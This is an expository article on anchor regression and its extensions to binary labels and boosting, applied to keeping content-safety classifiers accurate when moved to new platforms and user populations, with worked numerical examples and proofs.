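# Anchor regression and safety classifiers on new platforms and user populations: what the guarantee covers and where the anchor assumption fails

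## Safety classifiers, changing populations and the causal terms needed

Anchor regression is a statistical method for fitting a predictive model to data from several sources, such as locations, time periods or experimental batches. It aims to keep predictions accurate when a later source differs from the earlier ones more than they differed from each other. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues introduced it in *Anchor regression* (2019), using tools from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies how changing one variable affects another. The anchor is a recorded variable, such as the name of the source, and the method tries to make predictions robust to its influence on the data.

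Safety classifiers are models that score text or conversations for harmful content or misuse. Companies that run online platforms and AI systems train them on the platforms, languages and users they have data for, then apply them to new ones.

### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier assigns one or more scores to a piece of content, such as a comment, a prompt to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply or sometimes an image. OpenAI's moderation model for developers returns thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag for each category and one for the content as a whole. The developer then decides whether to filter the content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues,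 2025) describes how large social media platforms often sort content by score, with automatic action at one end and human review for harder cases.

The scores depend on labelled examples. On many platforms, human reviewers label content by applying a written policy, and engineers train the classifier to predict the reviewers' decisions. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that policy teams write these rules to leave reviewers as little discretion as possible, so that different reviewers reach the same verdict. For its own moderation model, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists de-identified real-world data, expert annotation, synthetic examples and active learning (choosing for labelling the examples that should teach the model most). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes generating examples from rules instead.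 The company used a written "constitution" of 46 policies to generate harmful prompts, and paired each type with harmless prompts on the same topic that use similar vocabulary but have a different intent.

A label therefore records a judgment under one particular policy, but a traditional classifier is not given that policy as an input. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the classifier has to infer the rule from what the examples with each label have in common. Newer models take the written policy as an input along with the content, so the rules can be changed by editing the policy, without retraining. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and the newer models are expensive to run on all content. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for a slower reasoning model to examine.

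Acting on a classifier's score requires a threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to choose one, which is to score a set of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of them scores above it. With 200 harmless prompts and a target of 5%, ten score above the threshold. This fixes the false-positive rate only for prompts like those 200. If harmless users of another product write in a way that earns higher scores, more of them get flagged. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on curated prompts and, for one detector on four chat models, measured rates between 11.6% and 27.2% on prompts from real users. If harmful content earns lower scores on the new product, the classifier misses more of it. These misses are harder to notice because true labels rarely arrive in real time, as Leong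 (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, so a classifier can lose accuracy without any error signal.

Some developers instead choose the threshold by reading the score as a probability. That works if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. But calibration is specific to a data distribution, and Moreo (2025) warns in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a score calibrated on one distribution is unlikely to stay calibrated on another.

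### Three ways in which a population can change

A new population can differ from the old one in how often each kind of content x appears, p(x), in the share of items whose label y is "harmful", p(y), or in the chance that a given piece of content counts as harmful, p(y | x). *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists these kinds of shift among the conditions a deployed model may meet.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of content, where p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a company trains a classifier on a newspaper's comment section and moves it to a gaming chat service. Messages there are shorter, the slang is different and abusers target different people, but a reviewer would give any particular message the same label on either platform. The classifier must now label many messages of a kind that was rare in training. Zhao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Causality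 Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, show that hate speech on different platforms tends to target different groups and to come in different styles. A classifier can then mistake signs of the group or the style for signs of hate.

Under label shift, the share of harmful posts, p(y), changes, but what harmful and harmless posts look like, p(x | y), stays the same. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) starts from Bayes' rule, p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x), which relates the score to the share of positives. The correction multiplies a score's odds by the ratio of the new odds of abuse to the old. For example, if one post in ten is abusive on the old forum and one in a hundred on a similar new forum, the odds of abuse fall by a factor of 11, from 1:9 to 1:99. A post with a calibrated score of 0.9 on the old forum (odds of 9:1) then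 has odds of 9:11 on the new one, a probability of 0.45.

A threshold chosen on one platform can also perform worse on another where abuse is rarer. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest on both an old forum and a new one. If 10% of posts on the old forum are abusive, 64% of the posts flagged there are abusive. If only 1% of posts on the new forum are abusive, that figure falls to 14%. A developer who knows the new share of abusive posts can adjust the scores with arithmetic and pick a new threshold without retraining the classifier.

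No such repair exists for concept shift, in which p(y | x) changes. A post that explains how to cheat in a video game may break the rules of a gaming forum but be allowed elsewhere, so the same text can need opposite labels on different platforms. Chakrabarti and colleagues observe that content which violates one policy may be permitted or even promoted under another. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) connects concept shift with classes that people define relative to a frame of reference, and "harmful" is such a class.

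Real moves between platforms mix these kinds of change, and sometimes the categories do not apply. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses the example of weather forecasting. Today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain, so it makes little sense to suppose that the frequency of rain changes by itself while the atmosphere before rainy days stays the same. An infection, however, can become more common while its symptoms stay the same, because the disease produces the symptoms. Moderation involves both causal directions, since an abusive intention produces the wording, and a reviewer then reads the wording and assigns the label. Any description of what a new platform changes therefore has to specify which variables cause which.

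### Platform, text, intent and label

Statisticians call a group of data collected under the same conditions an environment. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the example of data from ten countries, where the task is to predict well in all the other countries too. For a safety classifier, an environment is a platform, a language or a product. The classifier is trained on data from some environments and later used in a larger set that is only partly known in advance.

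A structural causal model describes how the data in these environments are generated. It has one equation per variable, giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and random noise. Because the equations describe mechanisms, one can change a single equation, keep the others fixed and work out the consequences. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph.

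The running example has four variables: the platform (A), the features of the text (X), the user's intent (H) and the harm label (Y).

| Arrow | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| A → X | House style, message length, slang, wording that users adopt to get past the local moderators |
| A → H | A platform's features and norms invite some intentions more than others |
| A → Y | Each platform has its own rules and reviewers |
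| H → X | What people want shapes what they write |
| H → Y | Some verdicts depend on what the user is trying to do |
| X → Y | Reviewers read the text before they label it |

Intent is a hidden variable, an unrecorded cause of both the features and the label. Because of it, a change in who uses a platform can look like a change in the rules. For example, most people who ask a repair forum how to get past a phone's lock screen own the phone or fix phones for a living, while many of those who ask on another site may have stolen it. If the label is meant to capture misuse, the same message is harmful more often on the second site. The text alone doesn't determine the label, so p(y | x) changes between the sites even when the policy is the same.

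No arrow points into A, so A is a source node of the graph. It is also exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the modelled system influences it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues express this by requiring A to be independent of the noise in the other equations. This requirement also explains the method's name, since Bühlmann describes the anchor as the "static pole" of a system in which everything else may move. For platforms, this is a substantial assumption. Leaving out the arrow from H to A means assuming that people's intentions don't affect which platform their posts come from. A site full of scammers is equally consistent with A → H, where the site encourages scams, and with the forbidden H → A, where scammers sought out the site.

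Hate speech researchers have drawn similar graphs. In *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (2023), the platform influences the target of the hate. Zhao and colleagues' graph is closer to the one here. In it, a "contextual environment" of moderation policies, demographics and political climate affects the writer's motivation, target and style, as well as the label. They treat this context as unobserved and assume that the writer has a true motivation, beneath the visible one, that the context does not affect. Their classifier tries to isolate that true motivation. The running example makes no such assumption about intent, and its platform variable is recorded for every training post, as anchor regression requires.

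### Least squares and instrumental variables

Anchor regression builds on two older methods, and a small numerical example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues is enough to show both. Give it a moderation reading. X is a single number for how aggressive the wording is, Y is a reviewer's grade of severity, and A is −1 on one platform and 1 on another, with equally many posts from each. For the moment the platform affects only the wording:

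- H = noise
- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

All three noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Ordinary least squares predicts Y as a multiple of X. It chooses the multiple, or slope, that minimizes the average squared residual, where the residual is the label minus the prediction. The best slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, here 5/3, or about 1.67. The coefficient of X in the equation for Y is only 1. The fitted slope is larger because aggressive wording is also evidence of bad intent, and least squares uses that evidence to predict Y. But users of platform 1 write more aggressively for reasons unrelated to intent, and the fitted line raises their predictions as if the extra aggression were evidence of intent too. Its predictions are too high by 2/3 on average on platform 1 and too low by 2/3 on the other platform. On a new platform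 with A = 3, they would be too high by 2 on average.

An instrumental variable can remove the contribution of H. It must shift X without directly affecting Y or H, and nothing in the system may influence it. In this example, A qualifies. The usual procedure, two-stage least squares, first predicts X from A and then regresses Y on that prediction, so it uses only the differences in wording that come from the platform. Average aggressiveness and average severity each differ by 2 between the two platforms, which gives a slope of 1. The residuals now average zero on both platforms, and they would also average zero on a third with A = 3. But the mean squared error on the training data is 5, compared with about 3.67 for least squares, because the method does not use what the wording reveals about intent.

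In the full graph the platform is not a valid instrument, because it also has arrows to intent and to the label. Anchor regression permits both arrows. It adds a penalty to the least-squares criterion for the part of the residual that the anchor can predict, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the resulting predictor has the smallest worst-case squared error over a bounded set of shifts. What this guarantees for a safety classifier depends on which new platforms fall inside that set, and on how much of the guarantee still holds when the output is a decision to block instead of a number. Whether platform, language or user group can serve as the anchor at all depends on whether users, their posts or earlier moderation decisions influence which group a post ends up in.

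## How anchor regression works and what it guarantees

Anchor regression, like least squares, produces a linear predictor. It scores a post with features X by Xᵀb, a weighted sum of the features, and learns the weights b from training data. Training uses the anchor, but scoring a post requires only its features, so a company can apply the predictor to a platform that did not exist when it collected the training data. The method differs from least squares in the criterion it uses to choose b.

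### Splitting the residual

For any candidate b, the residual r = Y − Xᵀb has two parts. The first, r_A, is the best linear prediction of the residual from the anchor. The rest, r − r_A, is uncorrelated with the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues choose the b that minimizes

E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²]

Here E is the average over the training distribution, and the user sets the anchor strength γ ≥ 0. Because the two parts are uncorrelated, their mean squares add up to the mean square of r, so γ = 1 gives the ordinary least-squares criterion. With γ = 5, an error that the anchor predicts counts five times as much as an equally large error that it doesn't predict.

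When the anchor is a platform name, r_A is simply the mean residual on the platform a post comes from. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes the criterion for this case as

Σ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ Σ wₑ μₑ(b)²

where the sums run over the environments e, wₑ is an environment's share of the training data, μₑ its mean residual and σₑ² the variance of its residuals around that mean. Suppose a severity model grades posts half a point too high on average in a gaming chat and half a point too low on a news site. Each platform then has a squared mean residual of 0.25, however well or badly the model ranks the posts within it. With only two environments, as Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, the penalty is a multiple of the squared gap between the two mean residuals.

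A platform that supplies 90% of the posts dominates the penalty, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise giving every environment equal weight when the sizes are very uneven. Small environments cause a separate problem, because chance alone moves the average of a few residuals away from zero. This makes the estimate of μₑ² too large by σₑ²/nₑ on average, where nₑ is the number of posts. Londschien points out that, with environments of equal size, this caps the effective anchor strength at nₑ, however large γ is. At 50 posts per platform, a nominal γ of 100 acts like one of about 34.

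Fitting the model takes no special software. After centering the data, one multiplies each platform's mean by √γ, for every feature and for the label, and leaves each post's deviation from its platform mean unchanged. One then runs ordinary least squares on the transformed data. In matrix form, the new features are X + (√γ − 1)ΠX, where Π is the projection onto the anchor variables, and the labels are transformed the same way. In the two-platform example from the previous section, average aggressiveness is −1 on one platform and 1 on the other. A post with aggressiveness 1.5 on platform 1 is 0.5 above its platform's mean. For γ = 5, the mean moves from 1 to √5, about 2.24, so the post moves to 2.74.

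Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificially perturbed, because the platforms lie further apart than in the original data. They fit least squares to the transformed data. If there are more features than posts, as easily happens with word counts, they add a lasso penalty to favor solutions with few nonzero weights. They warn that the p-values and confidence intervals from the regression on the transformed data are not valid.

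### From within-platform comparison to two-stage least squares

The two-platform example, with X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, is Example 2 in the paper by Rothenhäusler and colleagues. Within a platform, the variance of X is 2 and its covariance with Y is 4. The difference between the platform means adds 1 to each. Anchor regression multiplies only those added terms by γ, and the slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

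b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ)

At γ = 0 the slope is 2. This setting, called partialling out, compares each post only with others on its own platform. Aggressive wording is then most informative about intent, because the comparison removes the platform's contribution to the wording. At γ = 1 the slope is the least-squares value of 5/3, at γ = 5 it is 9/7 (about 1.29), and as γ grows without limit it approaches 1, the two-stage least-squares value.

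With many features, many different b may bring all the mean residuals to zero. In the limit, anchor regression then approaches the one that fits the training data best. Ten platforms impose nine conditions on b once the data are centered, and a text model with several hundred features can normally meet them with plenty of freedom left for fitting.

Econometricians have used estimators of this algebraic form, called K-class estimators, to estimate causal coefficients since the 1950s. Jakobsen and Peters (2022) show in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* that, where the two families coincide, a K-class estimator with parameter κ is anchor regression with γ = 1/(1 − κ), so γ = 5 corresponds to κ = 0.8. The newer contribution is a theorem about prediction on data that differ from the training data.

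### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that a linear structural causal model generates the data:

(X, Y, H) = B(X, Y, H) + ε + MA

The matrix B contains the effects of features, label and hidden variables on one another. The shift matrix M contains the effects of the anchor on each of them, and ε is the noise. The theorem rests on the following assumptions:

- The equations are linear, with the same B and M throughout the training data.
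- The matrix I − B is invertible, so the equations have exactly one solution. Any graph without cycles meets this condition, and some graphs with feedback loops do too.
- The anchor is exogenous: A is independent of ε.
- The noise has mean zero, its components are independent of each other, and both A and ε have finite variance.
- X and Y have mean zero in the training data.
- On the new platform, B and the distribution of ε stay as they were. Only the anchor's contribution MA changes, to a shift v that is independent of ε.
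- The predictor is linear, and its quality is its expected squared error.

Two of these are stricter than necessary. Londschien proves the same result when A and ε are merely uncorrelated, which lets some platforms have noisier data than others. He also doesn't require the noise components to be independent of each other.

The robustness set C^γ is the set of shifts v for which

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

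The matrix inequality ⪯ here means that (uᵀv)² ≤ γ E[(uᵀMA)²] for every vector u. Each u defines a weighted combination of features, label and hidden variables, and the square of the new shift along that combination may be at most γ times the average squared shift in the training data. If the training platforms do not differ along some combination, the right-hand side is zero and the set allows no shift along it.

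Bühlmann writes the same shifts as v = Mδ, where δ takes the place of the anchor. The new platform then behaves like an anchor value that may be more extreme than any in training. In the two-platform example, M is (1, 0, 0) because the platform affects only the wording. The robustness set therefore contains every shift t in the wording with t² ≤ γ. For γ = 5, this allows shifts of up to about 2.24 in either direction, while the training platforms are at −1 and 1.

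Theorem 1 is an equality that holds for every choice of b:

worst E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²] over all v in C^γ = E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²]

The left side is the expected squared error on the worst new platform in the robustness set, a platform we have no data from. The right side is the anchor regression criterion, which we can estimate from the training data. Since the two sides are equal for every b, the b that minimizes the criterion also minimizes the worst-case error. The result extends to random shifts, such as a mix of users that changes from day to day, if the average of vvᵀ satisfies the same bound.

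### Why the two sides are equal

The proof has four steps.

1. Solve the equations for the new platform. This gives (X, Y, H) = (I − B)⁻¹(ε + v), so the features and the label are fixed linear combinations of noise and shift. The residual is one as well, and can be written wᵀ(ε + v) for some vector w that depends on b and B but not on v. In the two-platform example, w is (1 − b, 1, 3 − b).

2. Square the residual and average. The square is (wᵀε)² + 2(wᵀε)(wᵀv) + (wᵀv)². The middle term averages to zero, because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift. The expected squared error is therefore E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)², and only the second term depends on the new platform.

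3. Find the worst shift. Taking u = w in the definition of the robustness set gives (wᵀv)² ≤ γ E[(wᵀMA)²]. Londschien names a shift that reaches this bound. With K = γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ, it is v = Kw/√(wᵀKw). (If wᵀKw is zero, no shift in the set affects the error.) The worst-case error is thus E[(wᵀε)²] + γ E[(wᵀMA)²].

4. Find both terms in the training data. On the training platforms the shift is MA, so the residual there is wᵀε + wᵀMA. The anchor is unrelated to the noise, which means that the part of the residual it predicts, r_A, is exactly wᵀMA. What remains, r − r_A, is exactly wᵀε. Putting these into the result of step 3 gives the anchor regression criterion.

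This works without knowing B, M or the hidden variables, because the mean residuals on the training platforms contain all the information about them that the worst-case error requires. The last step also relies on exogeneity. If the anchor were correlated with the noise, r_A would include some of that noise, and multiplying r_A by γ would no longer give the effect of a larger shift.

### The errors in Example 2

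In Example 2, on a platform where the wording shifts by t, the residual is

(1 − b)t + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)(noise in X) + (noise in Y)

and its expected square is (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + (1 − b)²t². The table gives this error for three shifts, along with the worst value in the robustness set for γ = 5.

| Method | Slope b | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 4 | Worst shift up to 2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
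| Partialling out (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 19.0 | 8.0 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 5/3 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 9/7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Two-stage least squares (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A company might train a severity model on two discussion forums, one slightly more polite than average and one slightly rougher, then deploy it on a game's voice-chat transcripts, where players insult each other constantly and mostly mean nothing by it. If the wording there shifts by 4, least squares grades the average message 2.7 points too high, and anchor regression with γ = 5 grades it 1.1 points too high. These numbers are only illustrative, because they come from a made-up model with one feature, and real platforms differ in many features at once.

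The protection reduces accuracy on familiar data. On the two training forums, where the shift is −1 or 1, the error is 4.1 with γ = 5 and 3.7 with least squares. Least squares has the lower error of the two until the shift reaches about 1.5. Beyond about 3.5, two-stage least squares has a lower error than anchor regression with γ = 5, because its error does not depend on the shift. In this example, a company that expects its next platform to resemble the old ones would get a higher error with γ = 5 than with least squares.

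Rothenhäusler and colleagues use the shift of 1.8 to argue that the usual methods are not the best choice for intermediate shifts. In this example, any γ between 1 and about 18 gives a lower error than partialling out, least squares or two-stage least squares. If one knew the size of the shift in advance, the best choice would be γ = t², here 3.24, with an error of 4.24. Getting γ somewhat wrong raises the error only slightly in this case, since γ = 5 gives 4.28.

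### When the platform also affects labels and intent

Unlike an instrumental variable, the anchor may act directly on the label and on hidden variables, because any entry of M can be nonzero. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give three small examples in which the anchor acts on the features alone, on the label alone or on the hidden variable alone. In each, the robustness set consists of shifts in that variable. So if reviewers on the training platforms differ in strictness by a constant amount, the guarantee extends to a platform with somewhat stricter reviewers. If the training platforms attract people with different average intentions, it extends to a platform whose users have somewhat worse intentions on average.

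This flexibility has a price, which is that the coefficients lose their causal meaning. Suppose reviewers on platform 1 of the running example grade half a point more severely, and those on the other platform half a point less:

Y = X + 2H + A/2 + noise

The platforms now differ by 3 in average severity but still by 2 in average aggressiveness, so the slope for very large γ approaches 1.5. The effect of wording on the grade is still 1, so someone who used the slope to estimate how much a post's grade would fall if the user rewrote it more politely would overestimate the drop by 50%. But a predictor with slope 1.5 has a mean residual of zero on both platforms, and on any new platform where strictness shifts half as far as wording, in the same direction.

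Bühlmann states that one cannot usually identify the causal effect of X on Y in the anchor regression model. Berarducci and colleagues show that identification can fail even when the environments do not act on the label directly. They simulate two environments and two features. The first feature causes the label, with a coefficient of 1, and the second is an effect of the label. The anchor regression estimates do not approach the true coefficients of 1 and 0 as γ grows, because two environments supply only one condition (equal mean residuals) for determining two coefficients.

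Losing the causal effect may not matter for prediction, and using it can even make predictions worse. Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulate a case in which the new environment shifts the hidden variable instead of the features. At every shift size they plot, a predictor that uses the true direct effect of X has a higher error than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5. In moderation, if a new site attracts people with worse intentions, a model should use wording as evidence of intent, and the causal coefficient leaves that evidence out. The coefficients can be interpreted causally, under further conditions, when γ = 0 and γ → ∞ give the same answer, which the paper calls anchor stability.

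### Choosing the anchor strength

Because γ multiplies squared shifts, the predictor is optimal for shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training. That is twice as large for γ = 4 and three times as large for γ = 9.

"As large as those in training" refers to an average over the training data, which can be misleading when some platforms supply much more data than others. Londschien gives an example in which 90% of the data have a shift of size 1 in one direction and the other 10% have a shift of size 3 in another. The mean squared shift in the second direction is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so the user needs γ of at least 10 to include the shift of 3, even though it is already in the training data. Least squares, with γ = 1, falls far short of including it. Raising γ to 10 also enlarges the robustness set in the common direction, which reduces accuracy on the 90% of the data that shift in that direction.

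Bühlmann suggests several ways to choose γ. A user can decide beforehand how large a shift to expect, or leave out one or more environments, predict them from the others and pick the γ with the smallest worst-case error. For a different purpose, estimating causal effects with instrumental variables, Jakobsen and Peters propose staying as close to least squares as possible while a statistical test still finds no correlation between the anchor and the residuals. For a safety team, Bühlmann's first option requires a guess about a platform it has not seen, and the second requires enough training platforms that leaving some out is informative.

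One can also choose γ without assuming a causal model. Suppose X, Y and A follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Each value of the anchor then has its own expected squared error. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the α-quantile of these errors equals the anchor regression criterion if γ is the α-quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of a squared standard normal variable). This holds because the mean residual given A is normally distributed and the variance around it is constant. Setting γ = 3.84 therefore minimizes the error level that 95% of anchor values stay below. Least squares corresponds to a quantile of about 68%, and γ = 5 to about 97.5%.

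The paper also has a version for anchors that are not Gaussian, such as platform names. It treats the shifts of all platforms, old and new, as independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero, and it gives each training platform equal weight. Companies rarely choose their next market at random, so the percentage is at best a rough guide to how conservative a given γ is.

### What the worst case averages over

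The "worst case" in Theorem 1 is the worst shift in the robustness set. The theorem is about the average squared error over all posts on the platform under that shift. It does not limit the error for a single user, message or group of users.

Example 2 shows that such an average can include large errors for some users. On a platform with no shift, some users have intent H = 2, two standard deviations worse than average. With γ = 5, the model grades their posts too low by (3 − 9/7) × 2, or 3.4 points on average. Least squares grades them too low by 2.7 points, and two-stage least squares by 4. Raising γ makes the model rely less on aggressive wording, which limits its errors when a whole platform becomes rougher but makes it worse at identifying the users with the worst intentions. If the classifier is meant to find those users, a lower worst-case average may not justify the larger errors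 on their posts.

The average also assumes a typical amount of noise. In Londschien's version, where platforms may differ in noise, the theorem uses the noise distribution of the pooled training data. A platform whose reviewers disagree more than usual can therefore have an error above the theorem's bound, even if its shift lies well inside the robustness set. Londschien regards this as a desirable property of the method, since a predictor can't do much about label noise and shouldn't give a platform extra weight because of it.

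The theorem guarantees that no other linear predictor has a smaller worst-case error over the same set of shifts, but not that this error is small. In Example 2, the minimum is 4.4 for γ = 5, of which 1 is noise in the grade that no predictor could remove. The guarantee does not cover shifts outside the set. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) shows that the worst-case error of every predictor it considers, including anchor regression, grows linearly with the strength of shifts in directions absent from training. All of these errors are squared differences between predicted and true grades, whereas a moderation team has to decide whether to block a post.

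## From squared error to a harmful-or-not decision

Theorem 1 applies to a linear model that predicts a numerical grade and is judged by squared error. Most safety classifiers predict a yes-or-no label with a nonlinear model. Developers train them on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, and act when a score crosses a threshold. Statisticians have extended anchor regression to yes-or-no labels and to nonlinear models, but the equality between the training criterion and the worst-case error does not hold in general for these extensions.

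### Where the proof stops working

In the proof, the residual is a linear combination of noise and shift, so a given shift moves every post's residual by the same amount. This isn't true of yes-or-no labels. Suppose reviewers mark a post as harmful when its underlying severity passes a cutoff, severity follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and 10% of posts pass. If every post becomes more severe by 1, the harmful share rises to 39%. A second increase of 1 raises it to 76%, and a third to 96%. The effects are unequal because a shift changes the label only for posts close enough to the cutoff to cross it.

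The noise changes as well, because a yes-or-no label with harmful share p has variance p(1 − p), which in this example goes from 0.09 to 0.24, 0.18 and 0.04. This breaks Theorem 1's assumption of unchanged noise. A developer can still code harmful as 1 and harmless as 0 and run anchor regression, but the criterion no longer equals the worst-case error over the robustness set.

The next step of the proof separates expected squared error into a noise term and a shift term, but expected log loss does not separate this way. With a nonlinear model, the effect of a shift also depends on the post's starting score. Even in logistic regression, adding 2 to the log-odds moves a score of 0.5 to 0.88 but a score of 0.99 only to 0.999. A threshold then keeps only which side each score falls on, and averages don't determine how many posts fall on each side.

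### A penalty for yes-or-no labels

Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, start from an equivalent way of writing the anchor regression criterion, as the mean squared residual plus (γ − 1) times the mean square of r_A, the part of the residual that the anchor predicts. They replace the squared error with the negative log-likelihood and the residual with a more general quantity, the score residual:

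−(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ + ξ (1/n) ‖Πr‖²

Here ℓᵢ is the log-likelihood of post i's label, r is the list of score residuals, Π is the projection onto the anchor, and ξ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. At ξ = 0 this is ordinary maximum likelihood. For a linear model with normal noise of constant variance, the criterion is equivalent to anchor regression with γ = 1 + 2ξ, so ξ = 6 corresponds to γ = 13. Kook and colleagues give no such conversion for yes-or-no labels, so nobody can read a value of ξ there as "protection against shifts three times as large as in training".

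The score residual is the derivative of a single post's log-likelihood with respect to a constant α added to the model's linear score, evaluated at α = 0. In logistic regression, the log-likelihood is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), where the log-odds of p are the linear score plus α. The derivative is y − p, the label minus the predicted probability. A harmful post with a predicted probability of 0.9 has a residual of 0.1, and a harmless post with the same probability has a residual of −0.9.

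When the anchor is the platform name, the penalty again depends only on each platform's mean residual. It becomes

ξ Σ wₑ (ȳₑ − p̄ₑ)²

where ȳₑ is the actual share of harmful posts on platform e, p̄ₑ is the average predicted probability there, and wₑ is the platform's share of the data. The penalty is thus a measure of calibration on each platform, in the coarse sense of getting the total right. If 6% of a forum's posts are harmful and the average score is 10%, the gap is 4 percentage points and its square is 0.0016.

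Logistic regression with an intercept already closes this gap for the training data as a whole. The penalty pushes the model to close it on each platform. Giving each platform its own intercept would do the same, but the developer would have no intercept for a platform that wasn't in the training data.

Because the gap is measured in percentage points, the penalty is weak for rare harms. Suppose 0.1% of posts on a platform contain requests for help with weapons and the model's average score is 0.5%. The model overestimates the rate fivefold, but the squared gap is only 0.000016, a hundredth of the forum's. A value of ξ that works for insults may have almost no effect on a classifier for weapons requests.

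### What Proposition 1 keeps constant

Proposition 1, the main theoretical result of Kook and colleagues, applies to models whose score residuals are uncorrelated with the anchor. The penalty produces such models as ξ grows without limit. Under the proposition's assumption that the mean score residual is a linear function of the anchor, that mean stays the same whatever value an intervention gives the anchor.

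Since the anchor is exogenous, the mean residual is the same whether we set the anchor to a value a or observe that value. The mean residual is therefore μ + ζᵀa for some constants μ and ζ. If the residuals are uncorrelated with the anchor, ζ must be zero, so the mean residual is μ for every a.

When the anchors are platform names, the linearity assumption holds automatically for the training platforms, because any list of platform averages is a linear function of platform indicators. For those platforms, the proposition adds nothing to what the penalty already enforces. It extends to a new platform only if the same linear relation holds there, which it may not with yes-or-no labels. For example, a model might have one feature, aggressiveness, which equals 0 for every post on one platform and 1 for every post on another. If 1% and 5% of their posts are harmful, logistic regression can match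 both shares exactly. On a third platform, where aggressiveness is 2 and 9% of posts are harmful, the same model predicts 21.5%, a gap of 12.5 points.

Even where the linearity assumption holds, only the mean of the score residual is constant. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that in linear anchor regression, by contrast, the whole distribution of the residuals stays the same in the limit of large γ. Kook and colleagues note that their own proposition does not cover the variance or any other feature of the distribution. They acknowledge that dropping the linear model gives up some of the theoretical guarantees, and they leave error bounds for new data to future work.

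Their simulations with ordered categories do show some protection. The anchor was −1 or 1 in training and 1, 1.8 or 3 in testing. When the anchor had a weak effect on the feature in training, a stronger penalty improved predictions at 1.8 and 3. When its effect was strong and the test anchor was 1, a value already present in training, the penalty made predictions worse. The estimated effect of the feature was also biased, even though the anchor was a valid instrument.

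The simulations used labels with four, six or ten categories, but not two. Kook and colleagues warn that an extremely large shift can push almost all labels into the lowest or highest category, and that this problem is most prominent when there are only two categories. In the severity example above, this happens at the third step, when 96% of posts are harmful.

### Anchor boosting

Many classifiers need more flexibility than a linear score offers. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, use boosted decision trees, where each small tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it. They developed their algorithm, anchor boosting, to predict medical emergencies. Applied to posts, it would work like this:

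1. Give every post the same starting score, chosen to match the overall share of harmful posts.
2. For each post, compute how the anchor loss (log loss plus the penalty) would change with a small change in its score.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts the most useful direction of change from the post's features. The tree sorts the posts into groups, called leaves.
4. Choose an adjustment for each leaf, using the first and second derivatives of the loss.
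5. Add a fraction of each adjustment, typically a tenth, to the scores and go back to step 2.

Ordinary boosting can compute each leaf's adjustment separately. The anchor penalty links the leaves, because posts from one platform end up in many leaves and all contribute to the same mean residual. When Londschien and colleagues first tried ignoring these links, they had to use much smaller steps and tune the step size for each γ. For γ of 50 or more, the algorithm diverged even with steps of a thousandth or less. Using the second derivatives in step 4 eliminated these problems.

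The use of second derivatives also explains why Londschien and colleagues chose their link function, which turns a score into a probability. The method needs a convex loss, one that never curves downward. With the logistic link, the residual y − p never exceeds 1, so the penalty levels off when the model confidently scores a harmful post as harmless. The loss for a single post stops being convex once γ exceeds 2, and their plot for γ = 4 clearly curves downward.

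Londschien and colleagues use the probit link, p = Φ(f), where f is the score and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its score residual keeps growing as the predicted probability of the true label approaches zero. A harmful post with a predicted probability of 0.01 has a residual of 2.67, compared with 0.99 under the logistic link, and at 0.001 the probit residual is 3.37. Londschien and colleagues describe the objective as convex, but their plot is for a single post. With several posts on a platform, residuals of opposite sign partly cancel in the mean, and the probit version can lose convexity too.

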